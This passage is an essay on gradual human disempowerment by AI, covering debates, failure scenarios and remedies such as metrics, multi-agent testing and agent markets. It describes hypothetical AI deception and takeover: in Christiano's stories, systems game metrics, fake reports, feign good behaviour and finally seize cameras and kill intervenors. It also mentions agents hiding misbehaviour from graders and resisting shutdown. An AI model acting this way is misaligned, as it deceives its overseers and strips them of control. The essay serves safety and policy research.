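His argument about guarantees does little to show that societal alignment is a separate problem. He cites proofs that checking a complex AI system against every possible situation is extremely hard and sometimes impossible. These proofs concern the worst case, so a system could still behave well in nearly all situations. He answers that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in 10 million tasks and does a billion tasks a day will fail about 100 times a day. This matters for safety, but these are failures of individual systems, and Davidson could count every one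 as misalignment.

Großmann's argument about meaning is more relevant to the dispute. An intention can't be observed directly, and it can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. After a disaster, people can therefore describe almost any result as unintended and blame a misaligned system. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time could reasonably have called it aligned. If language models later caused severe harm, anyone who judged by results would have to call the same system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed.

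If critics fix the standard in advance, as he recommends, they can no longer treat every disaster as proof of misaligned AI. The agents of the ten fishing firms meet the standard of serving their own principals, yet all ten firms lose. The rule also applies to people who want to show that aligned AI can ruin a society. They cannot call a system aligned merely because it followed its literal instructions.

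A fixed standard has its own difficulty, because AI can change what people want. Großmann calls this performative target shift. Suppose that in 2030 people want AI systems to act only for humans, but after 20 years of living with such systems, most think AI should also pursue its own projects. A system that starts its own projects in 2050 would fail the 2030 standard but pass the 2050 one. People have changed their minds about many things for good reasons, so the older standard is not necessarily right. It matters whether people would have changed their minds if the AI systems had not gained from the change.

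Großmann considers a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles that come from a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. He thinks this is more plausible, but that people would still have to decide what a fair process is. That is true, although democracies have long made decisions under procedures that many of their citizens consider imperfect.

His final argument, that aligned systems can still harm society, rests largely on the experiments with groups of AI agents and on examples such as predictive policing. This evidence is a good reason to test groups as well as single systems, but it cannot show what would happen if every AI system in a society served its principals well.

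### Christiano's stories of failure

Paul Christiano, who argued with Critch over the Production Web, wrote two stories that seem to fit both sides of the dispute. *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the difference between what people can measure and what they care about. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it is easy to check whether he did. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

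In a scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", institutions become extremely good at reaching measurable goals as AI improves. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors grow richer on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world. For a time people notice such problems and improve the measures. Then this work becomes too complicated for them, so they give it to AI systems with measurable goals of their own. Christiano says there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

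The essay also describes a faster way that people could lose control. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well. If developers favour systems that seem well behaved, they also reward those that have learned to seem so. Such systems might cooperate for years, until a war or a serious cyberattack made many automated systems fail at once. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from the chaos than from staying useful. People could also lose control without visible destruction if, for example, generals gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

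In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagined the slow version in a more competent society. AI runs factories, investments and military drones that people no longer understand, so they judge it by its results. Some early systems cheat. One puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from the city still look good. Engineers respond by penalising any trick discovered later and adding auditors and cameras.

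These repairs work for a long time. People become healthier, better educated and, by every measure they have, happier. They could still shut the machines down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. They train AI systems to warn them of danger, but these systems can always produce a frightening story, and people can no longer tell which ones are true. In the end the machines seize the cameras and data centres, feed good news into them for ever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

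Christiano did not offer this story as his main forecast. He assumed that alignment would be harder and that society would handle AI more competently than he expected, and he chose an outcome worse than he expected. The story takes place over about three years, and he thought it would be much less frightening if people had longer to solve the problems.

The machines in both stories are misaligned by a standard fixed in advance. An adviser that buys into a Ponzi scheme can predict that its client will object when she finds out. Christiano considers every machine in the 2021 story misaligned, because each tries to make things look good whether or not people get what they want. He introduced the dangers in the 2019 essay as the most important ones if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their users intend.

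The stories therefore support Davidson on whether the AI has to be misaligned, and Kulveit and colleagues on how the loss of control could unfold. For most of both stories, no AI needs to plot against humanity, and competition keeps people from stopping, so a researcher who looked only for a scheming AI would miss most of what goes wrong.

### Davidson's strongest case against himself

In Davidson's own scenario of gradual disempowerment, with its many competing AI companies, AI never seeks power but does not fully represent people either. Anyone who wants to compete must use superintelligent systems that direct more than 99 per cent of the value they create towards their own preferences and leave the rest for their users. People might still accept this because they could end up richer. If such systems made the economy 1,000 times larger and took 99 per cent of it, people would be ten times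 richer than before.

He therefore thinks self-interest might not be enough to stop it. Nobody expects to die, and humanity loses a future that few people think about. Hundreds of people make the decisions, across companies and branches of government. Some distrust one another so deeply that they reject deals that would benefit both sides. Many also hold beliefs that imply nothing valuable is being lost.

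He then asked whether the same thing could happen after people had solved alignment. Companies would know how to make truthful AI but might not sell it, because it would embarrass them and annoy customers who preferred flattery. Governments might prefer systems that justified what they were already doing. A company that didn't want to admit this even to itself might stop using truthful AI internally, which would leave its leaders without warning. A minority could still use honest systems to protect its wealth, but if it owned less than 1 per cent of everything and lost every vote, it could not change the outcome.

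Davidson found both scenarios coherent but doubted that either would happen on such a scale. AI systems will have to be truthful wherever customers can check them, and this honesty may carry over to questions that nobody can check. Employees also have strong reasons to want the truth about their own future. Radical cultural change has often depended on older generations dying out, which he does not expect to continue. A commenter replied that older people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave their jobs and fall out of touch, and that this would happen to nearly everyone.

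In the scenario where alignment is solved, every developer knows how to build a truthful system, but no buyer wants one and no rule requires one. The AI systems still fail to serve their users' long-term interests, so Davidson can reasonably call them misaligned. But better alignment techniques alone would not change the outcome.

### A takeover first, or a normal technology

Both sides in this debate assume that AI will become capable enough to replace most human work, and that many people and organisations will use it for years while that happens. Other researchers reject one of these assumptions.

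Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, expect the decisive event to be a takeover by superintelligent AI. On this view, an AI that can outthink humanity need not wait for voters and workers to lose their influence. Jedlička places Yudkowsky's work among accounts in which AI systems seize control rapidly. MIRI wrote in 2026, as quoted by Großmann, that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves the alignment problem.

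If one system did gain control that quickly, its goals would matter more than the state of the labour market beforehand. Christiano partly agreed, writing that if progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the usual picture of a sudden takeover, with much the same problems arising inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. Großmann criticises MIRI's wording for treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all and then safely continue. Even if one aligned system came to dominate, somebody would have to decide whose intentions it served.

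The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite position. They argued in 2025 that people should treat AI as a normal technology, whose effects will still depend on people and institutions. An AI that can do a lawyer's work does not replace lawyers until clients trust it, courts accept it and insurers cover its mistakes. Each step gives people a chance to object or change the rules.

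Großmann agrees that institutions stand between AI and its effects, but replies that they also change in response to what AI can do and what it makes profitable. For example, the German social courts that receive AI-written claims can slow AI's effects on social benefits, but they also have a reason to automate their own work. Institutions would protect people reliably only if the people who run them kept both the power and the wish to do so, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

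These positions are easier to compare by the premise on which each pair disagrees.

| Positions | Premise that divides them |
|---|---|
| Davidson's view and the view that the problem is distinct | Whether the people who formally own and govern things keep real control when aligned AI does the work |
| Davidson's view and the takeover-first view | Whether leaders will have years in which to improve alignment and reach agreements |
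| The view that the problem is distinct and the takeover-first view | Whether society will change profoundly before any AI could seize control |
| Davidson's view and the normal-technology view | Whether AI will replace nearly all human work, so that power depends mainly on who owns and commands it |
| The view that the problem is distinct and the normal-technology view | Whether institutions will continue to need people |
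| The takeover-first view and the normal-technology view | Whether a sufficiently capable AI could gain power that people had not given it |

Some people take more than one of these dangers seriously. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment by default if people align AI to its users and developers and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He thinks something more dramatic could easily come earlier, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligence fails.

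A slow loss of human influence could also make a sudden failure worse. One commenter on Davidson's post observed that fairly serious misalignment need not be catastrophic while the economy still depends on people. Another added that even terrible governments have mostly avoided starving or killing much of their population, because they needed those people. A misaligned AI that took control today would need people to run power stations and repair its data centres, but one that took control after machines could do this work would not have this reason to keep people alive.

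## What can be done at the level of markets and institutions

If institutions treat people well partly because they need them, a society can protect people from automation by reserving some roles for humans or by giving people influence that does not depend on their work, such as votes, shares and reliable information. Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, because an aligned AI could help its principal escape a destructive race. But he worries that such races will remain hard to avoid because competition occurs at so many levels. Whether the problem is distinct in the practical sense depends on how much of the work needed to solve it lies outside alignment research.

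### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin with measurement, because a government can't correct a loss of human influence that nobody has noticed. They propose reporting AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how far AI has taken over decisions, culture and law, though each of these indicators could be misleading.

| Indicator | How it could mislead |
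|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | If AI becomes very cheap, its share can fall while it takes over more work |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | A manager who approves every recommendation unread may still count as the decision-maker |
| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | An agent that reorders printer paper counts, but one that chooses a firm's investments under nominal supervision does not |
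| Share of popular content that people create | A human author may take her ideas from a chatbot |
| Complexity of new laws | Laws were long before AI, and a short one can give an agency sweeping powers |

Mathematical definitions of power have problems too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* examines one called POWER, which is the average, across many possible goals, of the best result a person could reach. This measure does not distinguish control from luck. A person who receives generous payments whatever she does gets a high score, so a population living on benefits from an automated state could look powerful. Another measure, empowerment, reflects how many futures a person's actions can reliably bring about, but not whether she cares which one happens. Someone who can set a lamp to any of eight colours therefore scores higher (three bits) than someone who can only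 decide whether her town keeps its hospital (one bit).

An indicator also needs a baseline. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues rely on an estimate of how well society serves people now, and that an error in this estimate would carry over into any policy based on it. For example, a government that overestimated ordinary people's present influence might preserve arrangements that already exclude many of them.

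*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking how many members of "decisive coalitions" are human. In voting theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. Suppose a board of nine decides by majority, and AI systems take over its seats one at a time. After four replacements, the five remaining people can still get their way if they agree, but after the fifth, the AI systems can settle everything without them. The human share of seats falls by the same amount each time, so a graph of that share would not show that the fifth replacement mattered most.

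Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people, which would require keeping staff who know how to make them. This test is more practical than most of the indicators because an organisation can run it as a drill. For example, a hospital could schedule patients without its AI for a day and see what went wrong.

Some proposals concern AI companies, which are handing parts of their own research to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking, among other things, the gap between the oversight this research needs and the oversight it gets. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies disclose which decisions they will not delegate, any case in which an agent made one of those decisions anyway, and how they stop staff from approving an agent's proposals without thinking. A company that looked less carefully for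 such cases would find fewer to report, so outsiders would need some way to check.

### Testing agents in groups

Developers could test for some collective failures before they release a model, but they rarely do. In August 2026, Anderson knew of only two kinds of group test in system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. One was a set of basic tests of what groups of agents can do, in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5. The other was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses.

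*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes what fuller testing would involve. The report was written for the Australian government and analyses options without recommending policies. A company would test all its agents together in a closed environment, starting with a few that have limited powers and adding more as it gained confidence. It would also cause failures deliberately, for example by removing an agent or corrupting its output, to see whether the group recovers or makes the error worse.

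Testing groups of agents can take many runs because there are so many possible groups. Ten agents drawn from five models can form 1,001 different mixes. Results also vary by chance, so each mix needs repeated runs, and running each one 30 times would take about 30,000 runs for a single task. The results can also go out of date quickly. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a few other agents, then six months later has to compete with dozens that have adapted their strategies.

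When the agents belong to different companies, no company can test the whole group alone, because it can't see inside the others' agents. A marketplace could require its members to test their agents together. The requirement matters because a seller has little reason to look for collusion that raises its own profits. Reid and colleagues report that several projects are building places to run such tests.

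Adding a monitor does not replace such tests. In the AI teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers often failed to catch problems. Anderson also warns that if bad behaviour earns a high reward in training, agents will learn to hide it from an AI grader.

Testing groups of agents takes much the same skills as testing one model, so alignment researchers could do it without a new field. It would help with price-fixing and flooded queues, but it could not detect people losing wages or political influence, because those people do not take part in the test.

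### Rules for markets of agents

Other proposals change the rules for how agents interact. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and together they produce a financial report that none could have written alone. Such a network might become dangerous without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and real financial systems.

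To enter this market, an agent would need a digital identity linked to its legal owner, and any agents it created would be linked to the same owner. Before a risky task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95 per cent of the text repeated existing entries, because clutter makes searches worse for everyone. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents.

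The bond and the fee make the owner pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people, as the charge on extra boats did for the fishing firms. Both work only if someone detects the harm. If cheating earns $200 and the overseer catches one cheat in ten, the bond has to exceed $2,000 to deter cheating, which a small honest business may not be able to afford.

Stock markets have long used circuit breakers, but Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit. They suggest keeping the limits secret and changing them, which would also make it harder for an honest firm to know what might halt its business. Competition can also weaken safeguards, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and buyers may prefer one without them. A safety certificate would help only if buyers were willing to pay extra for it.

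It would also be hard to keep the market separate. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concedes that a completely sealed market would be useless and that a crisis in a partly open one could spread to the real economy. Agents already spend real money. Reid and colleagues report that in January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them.

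Their report is most useful for showing who could act when something goes wrong.

| Setting described by Reid and colleagues | Example | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | An insurer's agents process its claims | The insurer |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Sellers in an online marketplace use pricing agents | Each seller for its own agent, and the marketplace for all of them |
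| Agents meet on the open internet | A shopping agent deals with sellers it knows nothing about | Each owner for its own agent, but nobody for the whole system |

On the open internet, there is no one to run most of the safeguards in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Technical standards for agents' identities exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues those identities. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. Without reliable identities, one owner can use many agents to pose as satisfied customers, or replace an agent that has a bad reputation with a new one. Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt as a precedent, because it made secure websites the norm by issuing free certificates automatically. They also found no way to halt agents across several platforms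 at once, and it is unclear whether an operator that ordered such a halt would have legal protection.

Liability may be easier to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues note that the law can hold a company responsible without identifying the employee at fault, and they suggest treating a group of agents similarly. This would avoid some of the difficulty Tibebu and Shemtaga found in dividing blame between individuals. But a company has assets and a registered address, while a loose network of agents may have neither, so victims would still depend on bonds and insurance.

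Much of this work falls to lawyers, payment companies and standards bodies. It would be useful even if every agent were loyal, since loyal agents can still fix prices or overfish a lake. But parts of it depend on aligning individual AIs, because the rules would fail if AI overseers took bribes or agents resisted being stopped. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. They also warn that anyone who gained control of the market's central infrastructure, whether a powerful person or the agents themselves, could turn off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

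Even in a market that worked perfectly, the profits would go to the agents' owners. People with nothing to sell and no agents of their own would need some other source of influence.

### An AI for every citizen

Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that everyone be given an AI delegate to represent their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend delegates, partly because they could keep up with competition that is too fast for people. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, find the clause that cuts the pension of the person it represents, explain it to her and lodge an objection. This would repair the part of the corrective loop in which citizens notice what a government is doing and respond. Neither source offers a tested design.

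Of all the proposals, this one depends most on single-AI alignment. A delegate that told its principal what she wanted to hear would be worse than none, because she would stop checking for herself. Even good delegates could add to the submissions that already strain public offices, unless governments found better ways to receive them. People who could afford better delegates might also gain influence over everyone else. Reid and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better deals in negotiations.

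If most delegates ran on the same model, they would also share its mistakes. Suppose 1,001 delegates each judge a bill correctly 60 per cent of the time. The majority will almost never be wrong if their errors are independent, but it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time if they all make the same errors.

A delegate can also give its principal a voice without giving her any leverage, because a government that doesn't need her taxes can ignore even a well-argued objection. Delegates would therefore work best alongside elections that can still remove a government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough by itself, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

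### Taxes and shares

Money is another source of influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on income from AI to support people and subsidise human work in important sectors. A subsidy could keep human teachers in their jobs and preserve their skills. It would do less for their bargaining power, since a strike puts little pressure on employers if machines can take over the lessons.

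Ownership could provide the same income as a tax, but it could take much longer to set up. In the earlier example of an economy whose output triples while wages halve, a 43 per cent tax on capital income restored the large group's share. A fund that owned about 43 per cent of all capital and paid its returns to the group would have the same effect. A legislature can introduce a tax within a year or two, but if companies had to give the fund new shares equal to 2 per cent of their existing stock each year, the fund would need about 29 years to grow that large.

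Shares may be harder to take away than benefits, especially if people own them individually. A government can cut a benefit in its next budget, but it would have to confiscate shares. Still, property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and people whose work nobody wants could not earn back what they lost, as workers can now. They would therefore need political influence as well as broad ownership.

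Alaska has tried something similar with oil, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the following year. The fund shows that a government can share income from a resource for decades, but that the amount remains a political choice.

None of this requires new alignment techniques. Davidson's own argument that people would keep their economic power relies on taxes and human ownership, which finance ministries routinely deal with. If power concentration is the likelier danger, as he thinks, these are among the most important remedies.

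### Keeping people in chosen roles

Governments could also keep institutions dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit how independently AI may act in certain fields, and restrict its ownership of assets. The European Union has had a similar rule since 2018, when its data protection law began restricting fully automated decisions that have legal or comparably serious effects on a person, with several exceptions. The obvious way around such a rule is to have an employee approve whatever the machine recommends.

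Kulveit and colleagues expect more evasion of limits that sacrifice more value, so it matters which roles are reserved for people. Suppose a country reserves jobs that make up 5 per cent of its economy, and this halves their productivity. Its output falls once, by 2.5 per cent. A broad limit that slows growth from 5 to 4 per cent a year would leave the economy about 25 per cent smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. A narrow limit is therefore much easier to keep. The best roles to reserve are those in which a refusal protects other people, such as those of soldiers, police officers, judges and vote counters.

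Even a narrow limit can be dangerous to adopt if rivals ignore it, particularly in the armed forces. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the strongest economies belong to the states whose people have the least influence. They regard limits as stopgaps that need international agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an encouraging precedent, but it covered only one decision, which neither side wanted to automate, and provided for no inspections. Checking whether an officer had thought about a machine's advice or simply obeyed it would be much harder than counting missiles.

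*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends studying how armed forces can make the most of people's remaining advantages over AI in mental tasks. This would make human roles easier to keep, but only while those advantages last.

### If the machines would decide better

Limits of this kind face Davidson's objection that keeping well-aligned and more competent AI out of decisions could be a grave mistake. A tired or prejudiced judge harms people, and a rule that keeps her in place lets that harm continue.

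*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. On this view, people can hand over many decisions and stay in control if they can still change the goals and take the decisions back. The danger is that many small and often sensible handovers will add up until people lose that ability.

Suppose, for illustration, that handing a decision to AI has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 per cent chance of failing. If failure means a permanent loss of 300, the expected result is a loss of 5.5. If people can reverse the handover after losing 20, the expected result is a gain of 8.5. Anyone who shares Davidson's hopes for aligned AI therefore has a good reason to invest in reversibility, because it makes handing over worthwhile sooner.

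Keeping a handover to AI reversible takes continuing effort. A city that lets AI run its hospitals would have to go on training people who could run them, perhaps for decades, and few people would want a career as a backup. The city could instead let the AI's authority expire every few years unless the elected council renewed it. That would be cheaper, but the council might renew it out of habit, or because nobody remembered how to run the hospitals without it.

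### What can wait

Davidson argues for waiting partly because, if things became bad enough to harm everyone, everyone would have a very strong reason to fix them. But that reason helps little if people have already lost the means to act on it. Suppose people do 90 per cent of a country's essential work, machines take over another 5 percentage points each year, and a general strike works only while people do at least half. Strikes would stop working after eight years. If cheap goods kept living standards rising for 12 years, most people would not feel worse off until it was too late to strike, although they might still be able to vote.

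*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly warns that the decline may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Governments may also fail to pay attention to it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes a scenario in which governments rush to rescue one visibly collapsing industry after another while people's part in the economy quietly shrinks. The scenario is speculative, though governments do often put off slow problems to deal with urgent ones.

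*Memetic Capture* argues that cultural change is harder to notice than a loss of income or political rights, because it also changes what people want. Boycotts and elections would then fail, because nobody would think to use them. The argument goes too far if it means that people can never turn against a culture they grew up in, since many have. It gives stronger support for recording what people value now, before AI has had much chance to change it.

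Davidson's advice to wait is sound for some measures and poor for others. A legislature can tax AI income or regulate AI-written content when the need arises, as long as voters still control the legislature. A citizens' fund takes decades to grow, and a country that stopped training judges would need almost as long to replace the experienced ones. Measurement is the most urgent. Recording who makes which decisions takes little effort today, but nobody will be able to find out in 2040 how many of a company's decisions people were really making in 2026.
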